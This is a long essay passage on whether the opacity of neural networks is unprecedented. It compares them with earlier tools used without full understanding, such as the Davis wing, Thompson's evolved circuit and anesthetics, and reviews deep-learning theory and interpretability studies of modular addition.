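In an experiment in Lille, published in 2019, the anthropologist Maxime Derex and colleagues tried to observe a design getting better without anyone understanding it better. The task was to make a wheel roll down a sloping one-meter track as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements. The time depends on how far the weights are from the hub and whether the wheel starts off balanced or with its center of mass to one side.

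The participants were students in 14 chains of five, and each had five tries. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterward, each participant predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs.

On the first participants' last try, the wheel averaged about 124 meters per hour, covering the track in roughly 29 seconds. By the fifth participants, the average was about 146, close to the maximum of 154. The average score on the ten questions was 4.6 at the start of the chains and 4.5 at the end, so measured understanding did not improve along with the wheels.

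In another 14 chains, participants also wrote down a theory for the next person, which made little difference to the speed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood it better but understood the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying arrangements that would have taught them about the other factor.

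Other researchers have since repeated the experiment and disagree about what it means. A team in Lyon concluded that people's ability to reason about physical objects matters to the improvement. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third run in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster. But the written theories, which the researchers graded from 0 to 4, also improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the ten questions were not associated with speed. Högberg and colleagues think the original test was flawed, because participants practiced building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

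This is a serious objection, and it makes "no better understanding" less secure than "faster wheels". It isn't decisive either. Each participant in Gothenburg could read the previous person's theory, so the theories might have improved partly by copying, much as the wheels did. And even on the more generous reading, people selected good arrangements before they could give a full account of why they were good. (They weren't selecting blindly, of course. Participants in Lille did better than chance on the questions from the start and mostly tried sensible arrangements.)

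### The Davis wing

A modern engineering firm can also end up with a design it doesn't understand. In the 1930s David Davis was trying to interest American aircraft makers in a new airfoil, the cross-sectional shape of a wing. According to the national-security website War on the Rocks, he was a self-taught inventor who kept his formula secret for fear of theft. Even apart from this secrecy, trained engineers could see no scientific reason why such an odd shape should perform as he claimed.

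The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti made the story well known in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Consolidated Aircraft had a model of the wing tested at the California Institute of Technology. The results were so good that the staff suspected their wind tunnel was faulty. The company licensed the design in 1937 and used it on the B-24 bomber. DreeseCode, an airfoil-software site that draws on Vincenti, puts the number of B-24s at over 19,000, though other counts are nearer 18,500.

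Davis had unknowingly found a shape that encourages *laminar* flow, in which the air next to the wing moves in smooth layers instead of tumbling, and this produced the low drag. Aviation History reports that the B-24's designers knew only that the drag was very low in the wind tunnel.

This case shows what people lose by not knowing the principle. Laminar flow needs a very smooth surface. The engineers who later designed the P-51 Mustang were deliberately aiming for laminar flow, so they planned to fill and paint its wings. People who don't know why a wing has low drag have no particular reason to worry about small bumps, and it's doubtful how much of the drag reduction measured in the wind tunnel remained on a mass-produced bomber.

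Still, the gap in understanding was fairly small. Everyone involved knew how a wing lifts an aircraft and how to build one that was strong enough. They couldn't explain one unusually good property, but aerodynamicists could within a few years.

### Programs nobody could follow

In "Science and the Compulsive Programmer," a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) calls the programmer a creator of universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver." The programs follow these laws exactly, but the universes can be almost unlimited in complexity. Elsewhere in the book, he describes large systems that teams put together over many years, patch upon patch. By the time such a system is in use, most of the original programmers have left, and no person or small group understands it any longer.

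In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Weizenbaum taught, Rosenberg (1980) argues that a system's incomprehensibility is closely related to the need to trust it. Weizenbaum himself concluded that many decisions should not involve computers at all. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, list law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among his examples.

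People could read every line of these programs on paper and still not understand them, which counts against the view that AI is the first technology of this kind. Maintainers could also change a line deliberately, though they might not find out until later what else they had changed.

But, as with the ATLAS software, a programmer had written each line for a purpose, so a newcomer with enough time could recover the purposes one at a time. Programmers had once understood the code piece by piece, though that understanding had mostly been lost or scattered. No one ever had such an understanding of most of a neural network's weights.

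### Thompson's circuit

The closest precedent for a trained network is an electronic circuit that no one designed. Thompson (1996) describes one in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, built on a chip whose cells software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, giving 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells and no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes a tenth of a millisecond per cycle, so many people thought it couldn't be done.

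A string of 1,800 bits described how the cells connected and what each one did. Thompson began with 50 random strings and tested each one on the real chip. A string's score depended only on how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. A program then kept the best string, filled the other 49 places by recombining good ones with a few random changes, and repeated the process. The best circuit in the first batch put out 5 volts whatever the input. After about 4,100 rounds, the output had no visible faults. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

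Then he tried to find out how the circuit worked. He traced every path that led to the output and could discard about half the cells and wires. Next he froze cells at constant values, one after another, and found that 32 mattered. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson supposed that such cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

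The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but faults appeared when he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the final batch of circuits to another corner of the same chip, the one that had been best performed about 7 percent worse. A hundred more rounds of selection produced a perfect circuit there too. Further selection was his only way to repair the circuit, because he couldn't have said which bit to change.

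Thompson's paper also explains why people understand most machines. A human designer can't keep track of every physical interaction on a chip, so she divides the system into parts she can understand separately, restricts how the parts affect one another, and does the same at the next level up. Engineers understand their circuits because they only build the kind they can understand. Neither selection nor training is limited to designs people can understand, unless somebody adds that restriction.

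This case is limited evidence because nobody relied on the circuit, and because Thompson produced it by automatic search in 1996, so it arguably belongs to the history of AI rather than to that of earlier technologies.

### The cases side by side

| Tool | Did makers know the parts? | Did they know the principle? | Could they predict untried conditions? | Could they repair or change it on purpose? |
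|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's steam engine | Yes | The cycle, but not the theory of heat | Partly | Yes |
| Aspirin, 1899–1971 | The molecule, but not its target in the body | No | Poorly | By altering the molecule and testing it |
| General anesthetics today | The molecules and some likely targets | In part, with much dispute | Well for dose, less well for new compounds | Partly |
| Livestock before 1900 | Not the genes | Only that offspring resemble parents | Poorly | By choosing the parents |
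| Hadza bows | Yes | Partly | For some changes | Yes |
| Davis wing, 1937 | Yes | How it lifts, but not why drag was so low | Only by testing | The shape, but not knowingly for smooth flow |
| Large programs, 1976 | Every line, if anyone had time to read them | In pieces, if at all | Poorly | Yes, with surprises |
| Thompson's circuit | Every setting, but not every interaction | Only guesses | Poorly | Only by further selection |
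| Large language model, 2026 | Every weight | How training works, but little of the learned function | Poorly for particular answers | By more training or new instructions, with surprises |

The language model's row looks much like the rows around it. Nobody could identify it from the column on the principle, where it should differ if the black-box argument is right.

But the table includes these cases because they are puzzling. A fair sample of what people used in 1950 would be full of door locks, bicycles, radios and bridges, and most of those would get "yes" in nearly every column. So the cases refute the claim that someone understood *every* earlier tool, but not the claim that someone understood most machines that engineers designed, which seems true for the reason Thompson gives. A network built by engineers resembles a drug or a breed of sheep more than it resembles the other things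 they build, which may be why it surprises engineers.

### Did makers understand the failures that mattered?

A defender of the argument can make a weaker claim, that it may not matter much whether Watt knew thermodynamics or Davis knew about laminar flow, as long as earlier makers understood how their tools could go badly wrong. An engineer who knows what will burst, and roughly when, can keep people away from it.

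Some of the cases fit. Watt distrusted high-pressure steam because he rightly thought it was dangerous. The builders of the B-24 didn't know why its drag was low, but not knowing this could at worst have made the bomber somewhat slower. Thompson couldn't explain how his circuit worked, but he could explain why temperature upset it. The circuit had no clock, so it could only measure time by the behavior of its components, which changes as they warm up.

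Engineers did not always understand why their machines failed. After Watt, they turned to high-pressure steam, and boilers burst on American steamboats for years while experts disagreed about the cause. One theory was that an overheated boiler broke water down into hydrogen, which then exploded. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia refuted this by experiment in the 1830s, with federal funding, more than 20 years after steamboats began carrying passengers.

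The record with drugs is worse, because doctors used some of them for decades without understanding their dangers. The Scottish doctor James Simpson introduced chloroform in November 1847. In January 1848 a 15-year-old girl named Hannah Greener died under it while having a toenail removed. Doctors then argued for six decades about whether chloroform killed people by stopping their breathing or their hearts, which affected what the person giving it needed to watch. In 1889 a commission in Hyderabad concluded that the danger was to breathing. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed in cats that light chloroform anesthesia could cause a fatal heart rhythm. Aspirin had been on sale for about 80 years before researchers connected it with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viruses.

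Breeders have had bad surprises too. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the maize crop in the United States. Most of the hybrid seed carried the same inherited trait, which breeders liked because it spared farm workers from removing the tassels by hand. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus.

Traditional techniques are vulnerable when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses manioc, a root that people in many places prepare in a series of steps without knowing why they work. Bitter varieties release cyanide, and the steps remove it. The procedure works as long as conditions stay the same, but if the usual materials run out, a cook who doesn't know what a step is for can't tell whether she can safely skip it.

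So the reply holds for machines that engineers assembled from parts they understood, though even there it has exceptions. People often learned about the worst failures of tools found by trial or selection only after being harmed by them. If neural networks resemble drugs more than bridges, the history of drugs suggests that some of the networks' serious failures will also surprise people.

### What is left of "unprecedented"

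Amodei's claim that the makers' ignorance is unprecedented in the history of technology is too strong. Surgeons have relied on anesthetics for 180 years without an agreed explanation of how they work, and farmers used selective breeding for thousands of years before anyone could explain inheritance. If something about AI's opacity is new, it must be more specific than its makers not knowing the underlying principle.

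The best candidate for a difference is that people have complete access to a network's parts without understanding it. Several older cases come close. Bayer's chemists knew the structure of the aspirin molecule but didn't understand the body it acted on. Weizenbaum's maintainers could read the whole program, but people had written its lines for reasons. Thompson knew all 1,800 bits that configured his circuit, but they didn't fully determine what it would do, since its performance dropped when he moved it across the same chip. A network's weights and architecture almost entirely determine its behavior, and anyone can copy them to another computer and get practically the same outputs. Yet nobody chose most of the weights for a purpose, and people still can't say what the network computes. No older tool in wide use seems to have had all of these features.

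This should make AI easier to understand than some earlier technologies, though it also makes our ignorance more embarrassing. Researchers studying how ether works can't record the state of every nerve cell in a patient, or test the same patient with and without a particular protein, but researchers with a network's weights can do the equivalent in an afternoon.

A second possible difference is the range of tasks. Aspirin treats pain and fever and makes blood less likely to clot. A steam engine can drive almost any machine, but it only turns a shaft, and somebody else designs the machines it drives. Users ask the same language model for a contract, a diagnosis and a poem. Ordinary computers are just as versatile, but a person wrote each program for its task. The wider the range, the less of it anyone can test in advance, so makers who can't predict what happens in untested conditions are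 worse off with a language model than with a tone detector. This seems to be a large difference of degree.

Ether, like AI, spread faster than people could understand it. Morton demonstrated it in October 1846, and surgeons in London were using it by December. Researchers still disagree about how it works more than 170 years later, which is far longer than language models have existed.

AI models are replaced unusually quickly. Kimi K3, for instance, had a successor within three months. By contrast, the ether in Morton's inhaler was the same substance that Meyer and Overton studied half a century later, so what doctors learned about it in the meantime stayed useful. Someone who spends a year working out how one neural network does its job may find that hardly anybody still uses it. Some of what she learned will presumably carry over to the next network, but she can't know how much until she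 has studied that one too.

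## Whether knowing the mathematics is enough

One reply to the black-box argument is that engineers already fully understand neural networks, because they know all the mathematics in them. If that is right, the argument's third premise is false, and it doesn't matter how networks compare with ether or the Davis wing.

### The case for "it's only mathematics"

A network's arithmetic is mostly the kind children learn. The exclusive-or networks only multiply, add and replace negative numbers with 0. A large language model performs much the same operations an enormous number of times, along with a few other standard functions. Anyone who has the weights can read each one and record every intermediate result.

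The training rule is short too. In its simplest form it is

$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of all the weights after $t$ steps, and $L$ measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. For each weight, $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which $L$ would grow if that weight increased a little. The program moves every weight slightly the other way, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$ (the "learning rate"), and repeats. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects.

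Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, go so far as to write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." Most scientists have to infer the equations of the thing they study from observations, whereas here engineers wrote the equations and can measure anything they like. What stands in the way of a theory, in their view, is complexity rather than opacity. (By "opacity" they evidently mean that something is out of sight, which is narrower than Humphreys's sense.)

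The arithmetic alone doesn't explain why a large network does well on examples it has never seen, but there is also a theory about that.

### Why large networks don't just memorize

Textbooks used to warn that a model that fits its training data perfectly will usually do badly on new data, because it has memorized accidents along with the patterns. Many networks have more weights than training examples, so they should be especially prone to this. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks fit the labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorizing them. Yet the same kind of network did well on new pictures when the training labels were correct. Zhang's team concluded that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization, the ability to get new cases right.

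Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that deep learning's ability to memorize noise and still learn simple patterns is not mysterious, because a much simpler model can do the same. Suppose ten points lie on a straight line, and somebody fits them with a polynomial that has powers of $x$ up to 150. Infinitely many such curves pass through all ten points, and most of them swing wildly in between. But if the fitting procedure penalizes each coefficient, with heavier penalties for higher powers, the straight line has the lowest penalty of all the curves that fit. If the points are pure noise, the same procedure still produces a curve that runs through them, despite the higher penalty. Nobody considers this polynomial mysterious. Wilson calls a preference that favors simple solutions without forbidding complicated ones a "soft inductive bias."

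He also argues that statisticians have long had the mathematics to describe this. If a network's compressed file takes up $C$ bits and the network learned from $n$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\dfrac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$

If a network makes no mistakes on 50,000 training pictures and compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, then with $\delta = 0.05$ the square root comes to about 0.24. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the network will get at most 24 percent of new pictures wrong. If the file took up 32 million bits instead, the formula would give a maximum error of nearly 1,500 percent, which is useless because the error rate can't exceed 100 percent anyway. A small file therefore matters more than a small number of weights. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this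 type to calculate that a real network with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6 percent of the pictures in a standard test.

Wilson treats other supposed mysteries similarly. As a model gets more adjustable numbers, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again. Many people think of this "double descent" as a peculiarity of modern networks, but Opper and colleagues described it in 1989, and it occurs in linear models. Nor does training need to be uncannily good at avoiding bad solutions. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until a network happened to fit its training data, and networks found in this way generalized about as well as trained ones. (Nobody recommends this for practical use.)

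This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the success of large networks defies statistics. But Wilson doesn't claim that people fully understand deep learning, and he ends by listing how networks do differ from other models. The most important difference for the black-box argument is that a network learns its own way of representing its inputs. Photographs of two people facing the same way may have quite different pixels, but a network that has learned to judge the direction of a face can represent them as similar. With most older methods, a person chooses the representation in advance. Wilson says it isn't entirely clear why networks learn theirs so efficiently.

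His theory also doesn't require anyone to know what the network has learned. Someone can calculate the bound from the training error, the number of examples and the size of a file, without knowing whether the network classifies cats or tumors.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and thirteen colleagues have in mind a more ambitious theory, which they call "learning mechanics." They hope it will do for neural networks what thermodynamics did for steam engines. They say that current understanding "remains primitive" and that engineers still train networks by methods they found largely through trial and error.

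Theory has had some successes. When engineers make a network wider, the best learning rate usually gets smaller, so they can't reuse the rate that suited a narrower one. By studying what happens as networks become infinitely wide, Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to rescale a network so that the best rate stays nearly the same. Engineers can now choose the rate on a small, cheap network and use it for a large, expensive one.

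The theory's advocates want it to predict coarse quantities, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They don't expect it to explain particular answers, and they concede that it will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own. In a footnote, they invite readers to try writing down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. They say people invented deep learning because this is hard to do.

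They also list ten problems that they expect the theory to solve within a decade. One is to define, in precise mathematical terms, the "features" that a network learns. A description of a learned function would presumably have to mention features, so the fact that experts have not agreed on what a feature is counts slightly against the claim that they already understand networks.

### A short recipe with a long result

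Lillicrap and Kording accept the premises of the "it's only mathematics" argument, that people understand the code that trains a network and have a complete description of the result. They reject its conclusion because they don't know anyone who feels they grasp how a trained network tells a cat from a dog.

They illustrate the difficulty with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long written instructional books on Go, but no short list of rules makes a player unbeatable. Any list leaves out rules that would improve play a good deal. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity, and a network that recognizes objects has to reflect the complexity of the world. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous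 song. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them.

On this view, the training recipe is short because most of the information in the learned function comes from the data. The function itself may have no short description.

Wilson says that good networks compress well, whereas Lillicrap and Kording expect capable ones to be hard to compress, but they mean different things by compression. Wilson needs only a small file, while Lillicrap and Kording want something a person could follow. Making a file smaller doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand; a zipped novel, for example, is much harder to read than the original. Lillicrap and Kording stress that even the compressed versions of image networks, which still had about 100,000 adjustable numbers, are not understandable in any meaningful sense.

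Their argument assumes that understanding requires a compact description, which seems doubtful. Neither the ATLAS simulation software nor an encyclopedia is compact, but people can understand one part of either without the rest. So a long description might be enough if it came in separate entries. Researchers still have to find out whether a network's knowledge can be divided that way.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that somebody may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and they don't claim to have proved that understanding is impossible. Their test for such a language is demanding. People should be able to use it to write a network that recognizes images or plays Go, without training one.

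### A chip with no secrets

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much complete information helps in understanding a machine, using one that people already understand. The machine was the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had already photographed the silicon of such a chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. It recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which is the kind of record neuroscientists would like to have of a brain.

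Jonas and Kording then treated the chip as if it were a brain and applied standard methods from neuroscience.

| What they did | What they found | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted transistors by their wiring, using results from an earlier study | Several "types" of transistor | The chip physically has only one |
| Removed transistors one at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | No transistor is "for" Donkey Kong; they do basic jobs such as adding |
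| Compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few tracked the brightness closely | The five they show had no direct role in it |
| Averaged the activity in each region | Rhythms much like a brain's | The rhythms were byproducts |
| Tested whether activity in one region helped to predict activity in another | Some real influences | In one game they missed an obvious influence, and in another they found a link between parts that work independently |
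| Summed up all the activity in six signals | Matches with the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | These say little about how the chip processes information |

None of this produced the explanation that computer science students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next, and that the part that does arithmetic contains adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

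The experiment is limited as evidence about AI. Jonas and Kording used off-the-shelf methods and recorded the chip only while it started up three games. They admit that they might have learned more from simpler programs. The study shows that a complete record of a machine doesn't by itself explain it, but not that such systems are beyond understanding, since people do understand the 6502.

Jonas and Kording knew it was a mistake to conclude that the chip had "Donkey Kong transistors" because they already knew how the chip worked. Someone who removes a unit from a language model and finds that the model can no longer name French rivers has no designer's account to check her conclusion against, which makes the prospects for understanding neural networks look worse.

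They also say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. It is easy to train a network that does only that.

### Adding on a circle

Adding two numbers modulo $p$ means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by $p$. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113. It was a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, but had only one layer and roughly 227,000 weights. It received the numbers as 113 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

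The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs, as if it had memorized a list. Its accuracy on those other pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), somebody discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

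Nanda and colleagues had the code, the data and all the weights, but they still had to work out how the network was adding. They found that it used a circle:

1. It represents $a$ by the numbers $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which mark a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$. Here $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$.
2. It combines the two points with formulas from school trigonometry, such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$. This amounts to adding the angles.
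3. It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, and the candidate with the highest score wins.

A cosine can't be greater than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which makes $c$ the right answer.

For an example small enough to check by hand, take $p = 7$, $a = 5$, $b = 4$ and $w = 2\pi/7$. The sum is 9, so the answer modulo 7 should be 2.

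| Candidate $c$ | $a+b-c$ | Score $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/7)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.62 |
| **2** | **7** | **1.00** |
| 3 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.90 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbors are close together. If $w$ were $2\pi/113$, a candidate off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, and a little noise could give it the higher score. The network avoids this by using five circles, with $w$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times $2\pi/113$, and adding up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbors about −2.

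Nanda and colleagues have good evidence for this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores, across more than 1.4 million combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse, while removing everything except the five improved it. They could also see the method forming during training, between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the network's results on new pairs hardly changed.

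Knowing this small network's code and weights is not the same as knowing what it does, because neither the code nor the training rule contains any reference to a circle. But Lillicrap and Kording's worry doesn't apply here, because the learned function can be described in three lines. That may be because addition is a simple task, closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go.

### The pizza

Other networks solve the same problem by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59. The first, a standard small transformer, used the method that Nanda's team had found, which they call the Clock. In the second, they disabled "attention", the part of a transformer that adjusts how much weight each input gets. The Clock requires multiplication, which the network could not easily do without attention.

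The second network also placed the numbers on a circle, but it took the midpoint between $a$ and $b$ instead of adding their angles. All the pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to find out which line a midpoint is near. The lines cut the circle into slices, and Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza. Its score for a candidate is approximately

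$\left|\cos\!\left(\dfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the center, and it makes the score depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Modulo 7, again with $w = 2\pi/7$, these four pairs all add up to 2:

| Pair | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
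| 0 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The right answer still gets the highest score every time, but for 6 and 3 its lead is very small because the two points lie almost opposite each other. The network without attention showed this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 percent, but with three circles it reached 91 percent. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its single-circle scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. With all its circles in place, the network made no mistakes, so nobody could have told the two networks apart by checking whether their answers were right.

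So the task and the training rule don't determine what a network learns. It is less clear how much the architecture leaves open. Zhong and colleagues mostly got networks to switch between the two methods by changing the strength of the attention and the width of the network, which are both parts of its design. They also report that the random numbers that training starts from can make a difference, but say much less about that. By a strict test, only about a third of their one-layer networks and a tenth of the deeper ones used circles. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve, and they left explaining those for later.

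### What researchers have found since

Both studies were early, and Nanda and colleagues described theirs as a proof of concept that had taken a lot of manual work. Modular addition has since become a standard test case. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity and cites seven studies, though there were many networks in which Zhong's team didn't find one.

Researchers now know more about how the method arises. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces it in two-layer networks to a competition among frequencies within each unit, which the random starting values largely decide. That would explain why two training runs can end up with different frequencies. The finished network's output is in effect a majority vote among its units.

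*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes simple networks trained on addition data with so many wrong labels that the networks got only 0.4 percent of answers right. Their weights still contained traces of the right method, and an idealized network that the researchers built from these traces scored 95.8 percent. Anyone who judged the original networks by their answers would have thought they had learned nothing about addition.

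Other researchers are looking for what the different methods have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims in its title to have found a shared algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) traces the difference between Clock and Pizza to a single step, where Clock multiplies parts of the two representations and Pizza adds them. If one abstract method covers both, the methods that Zhong and colleagues found differ less than they first appeared to.

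*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, considers grokking the setting in which researchers have most fully shown that they can track a mechanism as it forms. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier studies hadn't fully answered why training should produce this solution, since a network that can add with cosines won't necessarily learn to do so. Researchers were still working on that question more than three years after Nanda's paper, even though the task is simple enough for children to learn from a clock. Kimi K3 has about 12 million times as many weights as Nanda's network, and nobody can write down its task in one line.

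### Ordinary code can be puzzling too

As Schelling's coins showed, people can know every rule of an ordinary program without knowing what it will do. For example, a beginner could write a ten-line program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach raised the underlying question in 1742, and for more than 250 years no mathematician could say whether the program would ever stop.

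No general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "yes". Suppose a checker could do this. Take any program and put it inside a new one that runs the original with its printing switched off and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when the original stops, so the checker could also be used to tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs.

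In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for *every* program, so a programmer can still prove things about a particular one. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a network of fixed size that has a finite number of possible inputs and gives one answer for each, because in principle somebody could try them all. That would take 12,769 trials for Nanda's network. For a network that reads black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, it would take $2^{784}$, a number with 237 digits.

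If the gap between knowing the rules and knowing the behavior proves that networks are different in kind, then it proves the same of the ten-line program. The difference between a large network and that program is still that nobody specified the function the network learned.

### Which worries remain

The mathematics does remove some worries. Everything in a neural network can be measured, which is a good answer to the magical language that critics of the industry complain about. In ordinary use, a network doesn't rewrite its own weights, and given the same input and random numbers, it gives practically the same output. Its ability to handle new examples doesn't contradict anything statisticians knew.

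But all this is knowledge of the architecture, the training procedure and the weights. The black-box argument's third premise is about the learned function, so this knowledge does not refute it for large models. The premise was true of a network that adds modulo 113 until Nanda and colleagues made it false by investigating that particular network.

Wilson's bound is the most useful piece of mathematics here for someone who has to rely on a network, but it limits only the average error. A network that is wrong about 2 percent of patients overall may be wrong about most patients with a certain rare condition. The bound also holds only if new cases come from the same source as the training examples. If a hospital uses a network to look for tumors and then buys a different scanner, the bound no longer applies. The hospital's engineers can't tell from the training rule or the list of weights whether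 the network was responding to tumors or to some quirk of the old machine.

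## Whether explainability research removes the opacity

Explainability research tries to answer questions like the one about the scanner. Most people in the field accept the third premise of the black-box argument, that large networks are currently opaque to their makers, but they work on the assumption that this can change. Amodei, who calls the makers' ignorance unprecedented, writes in the same essay that recent results have convinced him that researchers have a real chance of deciphering these models. He says the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could.

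Some explainability researchers explain a trained network's outputs from the outside, others build models that people can understand from the start, and others study the internal workings of a trained network.

### What would count as success

Whether explainability research succeeds depends partly on who has to understand the system. In Zednik's example of a bank's lending system, these people include the teller, the engineer, the employees who decide on loans, the applicant, the earlier borrowers whose records the system learned from, and the regulators who check that it obeys the law. An explanation in terms of the network's internal representations might be what an engineer needs but of no use to the applicant. Zednik thinks many kinds of explanation are equally legitimate, just as one can explain a person's behavior by her neurons or by her beliefs.

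What people have come to understand also matters. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out, *structural* transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and *run* transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the data and hardware used. A system can have any of these without the others. For example, the designers of a balloon-borne telescope may understand its software perfectly and still get bad data because cosmic rays flip bits in its memory during the flight.

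Creel points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that does the training and one that the training produces. Engineers lack functional transparency about the second, the learned function.

This lack worries some physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest particle accelerator. One of its detectors registers about 600 million collision events per second, and the software discards all but about 100 of them. Physicists have considered letting deep networks choose which to keep. Creel reports that some called the idea "a nightmare", because they want to understand the procedure that throws away nearly all their data.

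Even if explainability research succeeded completely, some questions would remain open. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, distinguish explaining how a model reached a prediction from explaining the thing it predicts, as Boge does with AlphaFold2. For example, AlphaFold2 can predict the folded shape of a single hemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain never takes that shape without the iron-containing group it holds. An explanation of how the network makes this prediction therefore need not explain how real hemoglobin folds.

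### Scoring the inputs

The most common way to explain a finished network is to score each of its inputs, or "features," by how much it contributed to the output. A feature might be an applicant's income or one pixel of a picture. This scoring is called *feature attribution*, and it is a type of post-hoc explanation because a separate method produces the scores afterward.

Suppose a bank's program adds 2 points for every $10,000 of income and subtracts 3 for every missed payment. An average applicant earns $40,000 and has missed one payment, so her score is 8 − 3 = 5. Another applicant earns $50,000 and has missed two, so his is 10 − 6 = 4. Compared with the average, his higher income added 2 points and his extra missed payment subtracted 3, which accounts for the whole difference of −1. From this he can tell what lowered his score and what to change.

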